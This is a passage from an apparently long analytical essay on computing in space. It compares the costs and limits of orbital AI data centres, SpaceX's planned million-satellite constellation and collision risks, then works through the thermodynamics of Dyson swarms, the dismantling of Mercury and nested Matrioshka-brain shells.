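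The links between satellites are a bigger obstacle to training. After each training step, the chips must combine their corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes per correction, each copy of the model has about 16 trillion bits to share. Forethought says that commercial laser links between satellites now carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres. The fastest of these would need at least 160 seconds to send the corrections, while the step might take only a few seconds or tens of seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

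Google's Suncatcher design keeps the satellites within about a kilometre of one another, where links might reach one or two terabits per second. That would cut the wait to about eight seconds at best, but the satellites would have to fly in tight formation and aim their lasers precisely. The start-up Starcloud wants to dock its modules to a central spine and connect them with cables, but no one has yet assembled such a structure. Training methods that combine corrections less often would also help.

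According to ABI Research, Elon Musk has said that data centres in orbit will be used for training, which can tolerate delays, and not for inference. But delay is a weak argument against inference. A signal from low Earth orbit reaches the ground in a few milliseconds. Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites* points out that data from sun-synchronous satellites would have to pass through several communications satellites on the way, but a person waiting seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the added delay. The problem with training is the amount of data that has to move at every step, which tolerating delays doesn't reduce. Forethought's view that early computers in orbit will mostly run models is therefore more convincing.

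### Why another estimate is ten times higher

Andrew Cavalier of ABI Research estimated in IEEE Spectrum that using an H100 for a year costs at least ten times as much in orbit as on the ground. A note from the firm gives a similar ratio and attributes it to the cost of delivering the hardware and hardening it for space. The calculation follows Starcloud's first launch.

The launch price could account for most of the gap. At $7,000 per kilogram, launching the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1, which carries a single 700-watt H100, would cost $420,000, more than ten times the price of the chip. Forethought expects that putting a gigawatt of computing in orbit, with a mass of roughly 42,000 tonnes, would take about 280 Starship launches.

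| Input | One H100 on a small satellite | Forethought at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Mass per kilowatt | 86 kg | 42 kg |
| Launch price per kg | $7,000 | $100 |
| Launch cost per kilowatt | $600,000 | $4,200 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 70 in launch price and a factor of two in mass. Forethought also assumes ordinary commercial chips with cheap shielding, so it includes no large cost for hardening. Cooling accounts for almost none of the disagreement. In an earlier note, ABI Research allowed 16 square metres of radiator for a server with eight H100s, which draws about ten kilowatts. That is about 640 watts per square metre, nearly the same as Forethought's figure.

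ABI Research is therefore right about a small satellite on a shared rocket in 2026, but its conclusion that the cost is "financially impossible to justify" doesn't extend to a company launching thousands of satellites on its own reusable rocket. The firm suspects that SpaceX has another motive, to attract money for building Starships, and calculates that SpaceX could pay for the whole network by selling 30 percent of its launch capacity to others. But at 1,000 launches a year, SpaceX would have to sell 45,000 tonnes for about $300 billion, far more than customers now spend on launches.

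At today's launch costs, a large project would cost less than ten times as much in orbit as on the ground. Raising the launch price in Forethought's most expensive orbital case from $250 to $1,500 adds about $52 billion, bringing the total to $100 billion, 2.7 times the cheapest ground option. IBM cites an online calculator by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, that gives $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground. Forethought allows $25.6 billion for computing hardware alone, so the calculator probably leaves out the chips. Adding that amount to both totals would reduce the ratio of orbital to ground cost from 3.2 to 1.8.

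### The constellations proposed so far

SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch up to a million computing satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing them as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power". Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the full constellation's power at 120 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity use of all data centres in 2025 but less than a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output.

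The Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for a million data-centre satellites on 25 November 2026. The satellites may fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, in sun-synchronous orbits and in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* that the first satellite must be in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040.

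Blue Origin has applied to launch more than 50,000 satellites for its Project Sunrise, according to the Russian news report *Проект «Восход солнца»* (2026). The company aims to begin deploying TeraWave, its planned communications network, in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center*. Starcloud has also proposed a constellation. It plans to launch only its second spacecraft in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

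Google has chosen Blue Origin for Project Suncatcher's first heavy-lift launch. Google's *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* gives a target of early 2029 for satellites that each have roughly the capacity of one rack. Google's researchers think launch prices need to fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*.

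Musk gave an earlier date, saying in early 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought expects it to take three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, and thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first.

### Launches, chips and collisions

To maintain a million satellites that each last five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year, 80 times the number of Starlinks it launched in 2025. These would fill 2,800 Starships a year if each satellite weighed 2.1 tonnes, as SpaceX's own power figures imply, or about 6,700 at Forethought's heavier estimate.

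US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year from its approved sites, which Forethought estimates could carry about half a gigawatt of computing. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects no more than a pilot fleet because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that objected to the plan, but the gap between the 145 launches allowed and the several thousand needed exists regardless of that connection.

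Forethought describes a slow case and a fast one. In the slow case, 18 Starships each fly every six days in 2031 and carry 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit that year, while builders on the ground have added perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. In the fast case, at least 48 ships are flying by early 2028, most of them daily, and up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. The fast case requires rapid reuse by 2027. Starship flew only about four times between early 2026 and mid-November, so the slow case looks closer to the current pace.

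If launches did grow that quickly, chips would probably run short first. At Forethought's price, the full 120 gigawatts would need about $3 trillion of computing hardware, most of which would have to be replaced every five years. The same chips could be used in orbit or on the ground, so building in orbit adds to the world's computing only if there isn't enough power on the ground to run them.

Crowding is a different kind of limit, because it gets worse as the fleet grows. Each satellite passes others more often when there are more of them, so without coordination the total number of close approaches grows roughly as the square of the number of satellites. A hundred times as many satellites, spaced at random, would have ten thousand times as many close approaches. Starlinks already make more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. Forethought reports no confirmed Starlink failure from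 debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, and argues that the risk to each satellite doesn't rise with the size of the fleet. That holds for the risk from natural micrometeoroids, but not for the risk from other satellites if their orbits aren't coordinated.

One operator can prevent most of these by arranging its satellites in orderly rings. But dead satellites drift out of position, and if one percent of a million failed, there would be 10,000 of them. At 500 kilometres, the thin air would bring them down within years, but at 1,000 kilometres they could stay up for centuries. Fragments from one collision can cause more collisions, and this chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, could make a band of orbits unusable.

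Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, partly out of concern about collisions and failed disposals. SpaceX has promised to test new satellites at lower altitudes before raising them, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). This would catch early failures but not later ones. Old satellites that are brought down burn up and leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of satellites would leave 30 to 70 times as much as the constellations now planned, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer.

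### Power and permits

Orbit is much more expensive today, so its appeal must come partly from speed. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait up to five years for a grid connection. According to an industry count that Forethought cites, local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. If a company already owns its chips and they are useful for five years, each year without power wastes a fifth of their value. That is about $5 billion per gigawatt, more than the difference between the $50 and $100 cases.

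A satellite operator needs approval from only a few federal agencies, and one licence can cover the whole fleet. Canales notes that the commission did not ask SpaceX for a bond or an environmental review. Regulators may become stricter if thousands of launches a year disturb people near the launch sites.

But builders on the ground can also avoid the grid. xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days using its own gas turbines, and in Forethought's model a site with solar panels and gas backup costs slightly less than one on the grid. Orbital data centres can't compete with this off-grid option at present. They would become more competitive if turbines stayed scarce, local opposition grew and Starship became cheap.

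None of this depends on a limit to how much heat the Earth can lose. Cooling a gigawatt of computing on the ground costs about $3 billion over five years, less than a tenth of the total cost. If SpaceX built its entire 120 gigawatts on the ground and ran it on nuclear power, the computers and power stations would add about 0.0007 watts per square metre to the Earth's heat, less than 2 percent of what human energy use already adds.

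## A Dyson swarm built for computing

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 2.2 billion times as much as strikes the Earth. Satellites in Earth orbit could use only a tiny fraction of that. Even a disc of panels centred on the Earth and reaching out to geostationary orbit would intercept only 7.6 × 10¹⁸ watts, a fifty-millionth of the total. Capturing more would require collectors in orbit around the Sun, and a group large enough to capture much of its light is called a Dyson swarm. If data centres' power use grew by 15 percent a year from 55 gigawatts, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 260 years.

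### Dyson's proposal

The Dyson swarm is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wanted to know how astronomers might find an alien civilisation that made no effort to send signals. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), he argued that a growing civilisation would eventually surround its star and use all of its light. Its waste heat would then reveal it, because the star's whole output would emerge as infrared light.

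Dyson used the Solar System as his model. At 1 percent growth a year, industry would expand by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to two tonnes per square metre, a layer two or three metres thick. The outside would be at 200 to 300 K and would radiate most strongly at a wavelength of about ten microns. Dyson had in mind a home for living beings, not a computer, and he called the idea "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

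Dyson's 1960 article used the word "shell", and many readers pictured a solid one. According to a review by the astronomer Wright (2020), Dyson replied within the year that a solid shell was mechanically impossible and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects, each following its own orbit.

The Sun's gravity would crush a stationary solid shell because it would have no orbital motion to hold it up. At the Earth's distance, the pressure within a steel shell would be about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, more than a thousand times what steel can bear, and making the shell thicker would not reduce it. The shell would also drift. If it moved off centre, the Sun would pull harder on each kilogram of the nearer side, but the farther side would contain more mass, and the two effects would cancel exactly. Wright shows that the net force from sunlight would also be zero. Nothing would push the shell back into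 place, so a nudge of one metre per second would make it hit the Sun in less than 5,000 years. Separate satellites avoid both problems because each one orbits the Sun as a planet does.

### The computing rate

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works out how much a swarm could compute at the Landauer limit. He treats it as a thin sphere of radius R that absorbs all the sunlight on the inside and radiates as a black surface on the outside. A swarm can't store energy for long, so it must radiate as much as it receives. If the Sun has radius R* and surface temperature T*, then

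4πR*²σT*⁴ = 4πR²σT⁴

which gives the temperature of the sphere:

T = T* √(R*/R)

The Sun's surface is at 5,772 K, and the Earth is 215 solar radii away. A complete sphere around the Sun at that distance would therefore be at 394 K, or 121 °C. The sunlit plate described earlier settled at 331 K because it could radiate from both faces. Heat radiated from the inner face of a complete sphere lands on the far side of the sphere, so the sphere loses heat only from its outer face.

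The computing rate follows from entropy. Black-body radiation at temperature T carries away (4/3)/T units of entropy for every joule. The sphere emits the Sun's whole output L at temperature T, so it gets rid of (4/3)L/T units of entropy per second. But sunlight brings some entropy with it, (4/3)L/T* per second, and the sphere has to dispose of that too. The rest is available for erasing bits, at k ln 2 per bit:

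r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

At the Earth's distance this comes to 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of heat that an engine running between two temperatures can turn into work. It is 93 percent here, so the entropy that arrives with the sunlight reduces the rate only slightly.

With ten erasures per FLOP, the swarm could perform 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP per second, 200 million times as many as the bare Earth could with radiators at 600 K. With 2025 chips and panels that are 22 percent efficient, it would perform about 8 × 10³⁸ FLOP per second. AI chips slow down at about 358 K, so the swarm would have to be at least 1.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

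*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) estimates about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second for a swarm at 290 K with an efficiency of 90 percent. Before rounding, the figure is 1.2 × 10⁴⁷, almost the same as Wright's formula gives at 394 K. The match is partly luck, because the paper leaves out the factor of 4/3 but also assumes a cooler swarm, which reduces the energy needed for each erasure by nearly the same factor. The paper places the 290 K swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, where its own formula gives 394 K. A complete sphere at 290 K would have to be almost twice as far out. The paper's estimate in FLOPs is much lower, at 10⁴⁴ per second, because it allows a thousand bit operations for each FLOP instead of ten.

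Sandberg's swarm, described earlier, managed only 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures per second, a sixteenth of Wright's limit.

### Where the 4/3 comes from

The factor of 4/3 seems to break the Landauer limit, since it lets the sphere erase a bit for three-quarters of kT ln 2. Wright explains it by imagining a radiator that starts out extremely cold and warms up in small steps. A step from T to T + dT lets each square metre emit an extra 4σT³dT watts. Dividing by T gives the entropy that this heat carries, 4σT²dT. Adding up the steps from zero to T gives a total heat flow of σT⁴ and a total entropy flow of

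(4/3)σT³

This is a third more than σT³, the heat flow divided by the final temperature. The early steps release their heat while the radiator is cold, when erasing a bit takes less energy.

An ordinary radiator would not gain this extra third. All of its heat arrives at temperature T, and the additional entropy appears only when the surface emits light into empty space, too late to be used for erasures. To gain the extra third, a machine would have to build up the outgoing light in many stages, each a little warmer than the one before. Wright points to optical circulators, devices that send light arriving from different directions along different paths, as evidence that physics permits something close to this. With plain radiators, the limit at the Earth's distance is about 9 × 10⁴⁶ erasures per second. The earlier formula for a square metre of radiator, σT³/(k ln 2), therefore applies to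 ordinary hardware.

Wright's paper contains two slips that could mislead anyone checking the numbers, though neither affects his conclusions. He gives the Carnot efficiency as 1 − T_h/T_c, which would make every efficiency negative. The ratio should be T_c/T_h, as it is in his later formulas. He also writes the efficiency of a sphere at about the Earth's distance as 1 − √(300/6000) = 95 percent, but that expression equals 78 percent. The square root belongs only in the version of the formula that uses radii, and without it 95 percent is correct for a sphere at 300 K.

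### Why a bigger swarm gains little

A larger sphere is colder, so each joule can erase more bits. But the temperature falls only as the square root of the radius, while the area and mass grow as the square. The computing rate therefore grows as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass raises the rate by about 19 percent, and it takes 16 times the mass to double the rate.

| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Erasures per second | Material (Earth's distance = 1) |
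|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 1,240 K | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.01 |
| 0.39 AU (Mercury) | 630 K | 7.5 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.15 |
| 1 AU (Earth) | 394 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 173 K | 3.0 × 10⁴⁷ | 27 |

A sphere at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun does more than a quarter as much computing as one at the Earth's distance, with a hundredth of the material, if its parts can run at 1,240 K.

Chips like today's gain even less from a large sphere, because they use about the same energy per operation at any temperature. Their output depends only on the share of sunlight they can use as work, which rises from 78 percent at 0.1 AU to 93 percent at 1 AU. The larger sphere would therefore do about a fifth more computing with a hundred times the material. Wright finds that, at the Landauer limit, nesting a smaller sphere inside a larger one that runs on its heat does no more computing than the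 outer sphere alone.

A real swarm also shades itself. If satellites with a total area A orbit at random at a distance R, they catch a fraction

1 − e^(−A/4πR²)

of the sunlight. Satellites with just enough area to cover the sky once would catch 63 percent of the light, because some would be in the shadow of others. Wright calculates that a computing swarm with a given total area does best at about 70 percent of the distance at which the same area would form a complete shell. The satellites then cover the sky about twice over and catch nearly nine-tenths of the light. Moving them farther out would make them colder but let too much light escape.

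### A small swarm belongs close to the Sun

A builder with little material can't catch most of the sunlight at any distance, so the best place for that material is where the light is strongest. Wright finds that a single satellite collects the most usable power at about 1.6 solar radii from the Sun's centre. For erasing bits, the same method gives 1.8 solar radii, and Scharf and Witkowski find 1.25 for a planet, which has more surface to radiate from. Temperatures at these distances range from about 3,700 to 4,600 K, hot enough to melt or evaporate nearly every known solid. In practice, the best place is therefore as close to the Sun as the hardware can survive.

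The next table shows how near that is for a flat satellite that radiates from both faces. The last column compares the satellite's erasures per square metre at the Landauer limit with what it would achieve at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Highest temperature the satellite can stand | Closest distance | Sunlight (Earth's distance = 1) | Erasures per m² (Earth's distance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
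| 358 K (where AI chips slow down) | 0.85 AU | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 600 K | 0.30 AU | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 K | 0.11 AU | 83 | 24 |

Thermodynamically, the best place for the swarm is thus a hot orbit close to the Sun. A satellite orbiting the Earth gets no more sunlight than any other at that distance from the Sun, and it absorbs heat from the Earth. A small, hot swarm would also have shorter signal delays. Light crosses a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun in six and a half minutes, compared with 17 minutes for one at the Earth's distance. Earth orbit's advantage is being close to factories, repairs and users.

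Today's hardware can hardly use this advantage. A flat satellite with ordinary AI chips could move only 15 percent closer to the Sun before it overheated. One with separate radiators turned edge-on to the Sun could go closer, but its solar cells would still face the light, and silicon cells lose efficiency as they warm.

Getting there from the Earth also requires large changes in speed. The Earth moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, and a satellite leaving it has to lose about 17 kilometres per second to fall to 0.1 AU. It then has to change speed by even more to enter a circular orbit there. Reaching low Earth orbit takes less than 10 kilometres per second. A builder who wanted a large swarm near the Sun would do better to use material found there.

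### Taking Mercury apart

A full swarm needs a planet's worth of material. Wright notes that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would have about the mass of the Earth. Satellites can be much thinner, but computers are heavy. The 150-kilowatt satellite in the earlier example carried about half a tonne of computers. At that ratio, a swarm that used 22 percent of the Sun's output for computing would need 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms of computers, or 85 percent of the mass of Mercury, not counting panels or radiators.

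Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, proposed dismantling Mercury to build a swarm. They wanted to show that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, which they estimated would take about six hours of the Sun's output. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* quotes a research team that argues planets are the largest source of material, and that the easiest design uses Mercury and puts the swarm at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Mercury has weak gravity and almost no atmosphere, and sunlight there is 6.7 times as strong as at Earth.

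In the plan, machines mine Mercury and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors send power back to the planet to run more mines and launchers. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the plan by the blogger thequantummilkman, describes the result as an ever-expanding fleet of satellites. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the whole job would take about three decades.

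The plan would be far too slow without this feedback. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 80 minutes, but even perfect solar panels would take more than 300,000 years to collect it from the sunlight that falls on Mercury.

Launching a kilogram from Mercury's surface at escape velocity takes nine megajoules. A solar panel as light as those on the latest Starlinks would produce about 600 watts per kilogram in the stronger sunlight there, if it could stand the heat. At that rate, it would generate the energy used to launch it in about four hours. Even if manufacturing took a hundred times as much energy as launching, the panel would generate the energy used for both in less than three weeks.

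Energy would therefore not limit the speed of construction, but factories might. A swarm that began with one square kilometre of panels would have to double 55 times to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. To finish in 30 years at a steady rate, it would have to double every six and a half months, and half of the swarm would be added in the last doubling.

The three-decade figure depends on an industrial explosion in which machines double in number every half year, and whether they could multiply that fast is the main uncertainty. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task without human help. Living things copy themselves from simple materials, so they think machines should be able to as well, and that scale is then no obstacle. But they also mention a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas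 for a self-copying probe, which would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make one copy. At that rate, 55 doublings would take more than 27,000 years. They expect later designs to be far better, and Freitas's probe was slow mostly because it had to gather fuel for fusion, which a solar-powered factory would not need. Still, nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw rock.

### Waste heat on Mercury

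The collectors would convert sunlight into electricity, shed the unavoidable waste heat in space, and send the power to Mercury as microwaves. Some critics in online discussions argue that the second law of thermodynamics forbids the plan, because mirrors cannot concentrate sunlight enough to make a surface hotter than the Sun. The law does limit mirrors in this way, but it sets no such limit on how much microwave power a builder can direct at a planet.

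The mines and launchers would turn some of the power they receive into heat, which Mercury's surface would have to radiate away. Lifting all of the planet's material in 30 years would take an average of 1.9 × 10²¹ watts, not counting waste. At 1,000 K, hot enough to destroy most machinery, the surface could radiate only 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. The mines and launchers could then waste no more than about 0.2 percent of the energy that went into lifting, far less than any large machine wastes. If they wasted as much energy as went into lifting, the surface would have to reach about 4,600 K.

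Material launched from Mercury can carry heat away with it. A kilogram of rock that leaves 700 degrees warmer than it started carries off about 0.7 megajoules, roughly an eighth of the average energy needed to lift a kilogram as the planet shrinks. If launchers were about 90 percent efficient and nearly all the refining and manufacturing took place in space, the waste heat could leave with the cargo. The margin would narrow as the mines went deeper, because Mercury's interior is already hot. A builder willing to take thousands of years could rely on radiation alone to remove the heat.

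This objection makes three decades look optimistic but doesn't rule out the project. It also applies only to dismantling most of a planet. A swarm that collected one percent of the Sun's light would need one percent of the material, and building it would release far less heat on Mercury. The swarm would still receive 22 million times the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

### Collisions

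Satellites that follow separate orbits can run into one another. To catch light going in every direction, a full swarm needs orbits tilted at every angle, and satellites on differently tilted orbits cross at tens of kilometres per second. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how soon a satellite would be hit if guidance failed and the orbits became random. For a thick swarm, the time is roughly

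t_orb / 2πF

where t_orb is the time one orbit takes and F is the total area of the satellites divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. A full swarm at the Earth's distance has F = 1 and an orbit of one year, so each satellite would suffer a collision within about two months. At Mercury's distance this shrinks to two weeks. The hot orbits that are best for computing are therefore also the most dangerous.

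Kessler syndrome, the chain reaction described earlier, would spread the destruction faster than that. Two satellites at the Earth's distance from the Sun might collide at 30 kilometres per second. At that speed, and with the material strength Lacki assumes, a fragment with 1/4,500 of a satellite's mass would carry enough energy to shatter the satellite. He estimates that the cascade would break up a full, abandoned swarm in little more than two days.

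Arranging the satellites in orderly belts would do little to delay the first collision once they begin to wander. Each belt could have its own tilt and distance from the Sun, so that no two belts cross. In *Dust to Dust*, Lacki (2026) explains that satellites within a belt move more slowly relative to one another but are also packed more closely, and the two effects cancel. The time to the first collision is therefore about the same as for random orbits, although the early collisions may be too gentle to do damage.

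Planets would eventually disturb even a perfect arrangement. Jupiter's gravity can turn a steeply tilted circular orbit into a long, narrow one and back again (the Lidov–Kozai effect). Lacki estimates that a full cycle takes about 150,000 years at the Earth's distance from the Sun. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), Jupiter would destroy an untended swarm around the Sun within several hundred thousand years. The builder could prevent this by removing the planets, and might also want their material.

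Lacki assumes that nobody is steering the satellites because he is asking whether astronomers could find swarms whose builders have died out. A working computer's satellites would have guidance and could also use sunlight to steer. Light pressure could move a satellite as heavy for its panel area as SpaceX's design (about four kilograms per square metre) tens of thousands of kilometres in a hundred days without propellant. Coping with failures would be harder. A full swarm of satellites with 500 square metres of panel each would have about 6 × 10²⁰ members at the Earth's distance. If one in a billion were out of control, the rest would have to avoid or remove some 600 billion dead satellites. A full swarm could last as long as it was maintained, but a general breakdown of even a few weeks might destroy it.

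A smaller swarm is much safer. If a swarm caught one percent of the sunlight, each satellite would collide about once every 16 years, even on random orbits. A narrow belt can avoid steeply tilted orbits. A belt 10,000 kilometres high at the Earth's distance would catch a thirty-thousandth of the Sun's light, which is more than 70,000 times what strikes the Earth. Its satellites would drift up and down past one another at about a metre per second, slowly enough for many of them to survive a collision.

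Another way to avoid crossing orbits is to hover. A very light mirror can do this if the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity, and a sphere of such mirrors is called a Dyson bubble. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) shows that the simplest version is unstable, because gravity and light pressure weaken with distance in the same way and so nothing brings a drifting mirror back. The paper then looks for designs that stabilise themselves without active control. Weight is a bigger difficulty for a computer. A perfect mirror can hover only if it weighs less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, and SpaceX's satellite weighs almost 3,000 times as much. Hovering mirrors might still direct light to heavier computers elsewhere.

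### Searches for swarms around other stars

Astronomers have looked for the infrared glow that Dyson predicted and have found no convincing example. Wright reports that a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars produced no good candidates, and that the four best candidates from an all-sky survey by IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983, were probably distant red giants. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, led by Matías Suazo of Uppsala University, selected seven candidates from about five million stars. Radio astronomers soon found sources close to three of them. These sources are probably dusty background galaxies, whose light would explain the excess infrared. In 2025 sharper radio images of one of the three showed what looks like the active core of such a galaxy. The other four still have no firm explanation, though similar galaxies or ordinary dust are more likely than a swarm. The lack of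 detections is weak evidence about whether anyone could build a swarm, since one might be too small to notice, and Lacki estimates that an abandoned one would soon become dust.

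## Nested shells and cold, distant computers

A Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would give off all the energy it received as heat at 394 K. That heat could still drive an engine if there were somewhere colder to send it, and an ideal computer erases more bits per joule when it is cold. A Matrioshka brain is meant to exploit both facts by surrounding one swarm with others that run on its heat. Other proposals put the computers far from the Sun or delay the computing until the universe is colder.

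### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

The futurist Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain in 1997 and named it after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost swarm computes with sunlight and radiates heat outwards. The next swarm runs on that heat at a lower temperature and passes its own heat to the one outside it. Bradbury wanted as much computing as a star's energy allows, so he accepted the long signal delays that a Jupiter brain is meant to avoid.

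Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, sees no reason why a second swarm couldn't use the first as its heat source and lower the temperature to perhaps 100 K. Scharf and Witkowski also suggest reusing the heat somewhere colder, but they leave open how a builder would get useful work out of it.

Wright gives an example with five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K. The table adds each shell's distance from the Sun, calculated with his temperature formula, and hardware that might work at that temperature. The last column gives the work that an ideal engine in each shell could extract from the heat of the shell inside it (or from sunlight, for the innermost shell).

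| Temperature | Distance (AU) | Area (shell at 1 AU = 1) | Possible hardware | Usable work (Sun's output = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.024 | Diamond-like molecular machinery | 0.83 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 3 | Silicon chips | 0.70 |
| 100 K | 15 | 240 | Cooled silicon chips | 0.67 |
| 30 K | 170 | 30,000 | Superconducting circuits | 0.70 |
| 10 K | 1,500 | 2.4 million | Superconducting circuits | 0.67 |

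The shells' combined work is about 3.6 times the Sun's output. This is possible without creating energy because computers turn work back into heat, which the next shell can use. The first shell converts 83 percent of the sunlight into electricity, its computers turn all of that electricity into heat at 1,000 K, and the second shell can then convert 70 percent of the heat into electricity.

### Why the inner shell adds nothing

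At the Landauer limit, however, usable work is the wrong thing to count, because a joule of work erases fewer bits in a hot shell than in a cold one. Wright counts the erasures instead. Let the inner shell have temperature T₁ and the outer one T₂, and write C for 4L/(3k ln 2), where L is the Sun's output. His formula for a single swarm then gives the inner shell a rate of

r₁ = C(1/T₁ − 1/T*)

where T* is the temperature of the Sun's surface. The outer shell draws its energy from the inner shell instead of the Sun, so T₁ replaces T* in its formula:

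r₂ = C(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

Adding the two rates cancels the terms in T₁:

r₁ + r₂ = C(1/T₂ − 1/T*)

Nested shells together erase bits at exactly the rate that the outer shell could alone. For example, a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun could erase 7.5 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, and a second shell at the Earth's distance, running on the heat of the first, could erase another 5.1 × 10⁴⁶. A single shell at the Earth's distance could erase the same total, 12.6 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, by itself.

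Every erasure adds entropy to the light that leaves the system, and at a given temperature that light can carry only a limited amount. Erasures in the inner shell use up part of this capacity, leaving less for the outer shell. Adding more shells in between doesn't help, because their temperatures cancel in the same way.

With less efficient engines, adding the inner shell reduces the total number of bits erased per second. Wright considers engines with an efficiency of 1 − √(T_c/T_h), a standard estimate for a heat engine running at maximum power between a hot temperature T_h and a cold temperature T_c. The single shell at the Earth's distance would then erase 10.0 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, but the pair would erase only 8.5 × 10⁴⁶, because energy is lost in two conversions instead of one. The inner shell would also need its own collectors, radiators and guidance.

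There is still a modest case for an inner shell if the engines are nearly perfect. In the example, it would do 60 percent of the work, with shorter signal delays. A builder who had started with a small swarm near the Sun could therefore keep it running after adding a larger one, but the two together would do no more work than the larger one alone.

### When several shells help

Wright makes an exception for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. (His conclusion says they compute "below" the limit, meaning less efficiently.) Present AI chips are an example. How much they compute depends on how much usable work they receive, not on their temperature, so the five shells would do about 3.6 times as much computing as one shell that used all the Sun's output. An unlimited number of shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would raise this only to 5.4 times.

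Each further shell needs far more material than the last. A builder with ordinary silicon chips could put a first shell at 358 K, about 1.2 AU from the Sun, and use 94 percent of the Sun's output. A second shell at 100 K would add another 72 percent, but it would need 164 times the area. The same material could surround 164 more stars like the Sun, if the builder could reach them.

Better chips would also help much more than extra shells. The chips of 2025 are about three million times less efficient than an ideal chip, while nesting gives a factor of 5.4 at most. As chips approached the Landauer limit, the advantage of nesting would disappear. A Matrioshka brain therefore suits only a builder who has an enormous amount of material but can't make efficient chips, which is an unlikely combination.

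### More per second or more in total

A colder computer can erase more bits per joule, since that number scales as 1/T, but it erases fewer bits per second for each square metre of radiator, since that rate scales as T³.

The table compares an ideal computer running at 300 K and at 30 K. The computer has 1,000 square metres of black radiator and a store of 10¹⁵ joules, roughly what three kilograms of deuterium would release in a fusion reactor.

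| | 300 K | 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 459 kilowatts | 46 watts |
| Erasures per second | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Time until the energy runs out | 69 years | 690,000 years |
| Total erasures | 3.5 × 10³⁵ | 3.5 × 10³⁶ |

The cold computer does ten times as much work in total, but at a thousandth of the speed, so it takes ten thousand times as long. If the builder could keep refuelling the hot computer, it would have done more work than the cold one at any date.

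Sunlight arrives at a roughly fixed rate, so a builder who already captures nearly all of it can get more computing only by using each joule better, which favours colder computers. If most of the light is still escaping, the builder does better to collect more of it close to the Sun.

### Dark planets

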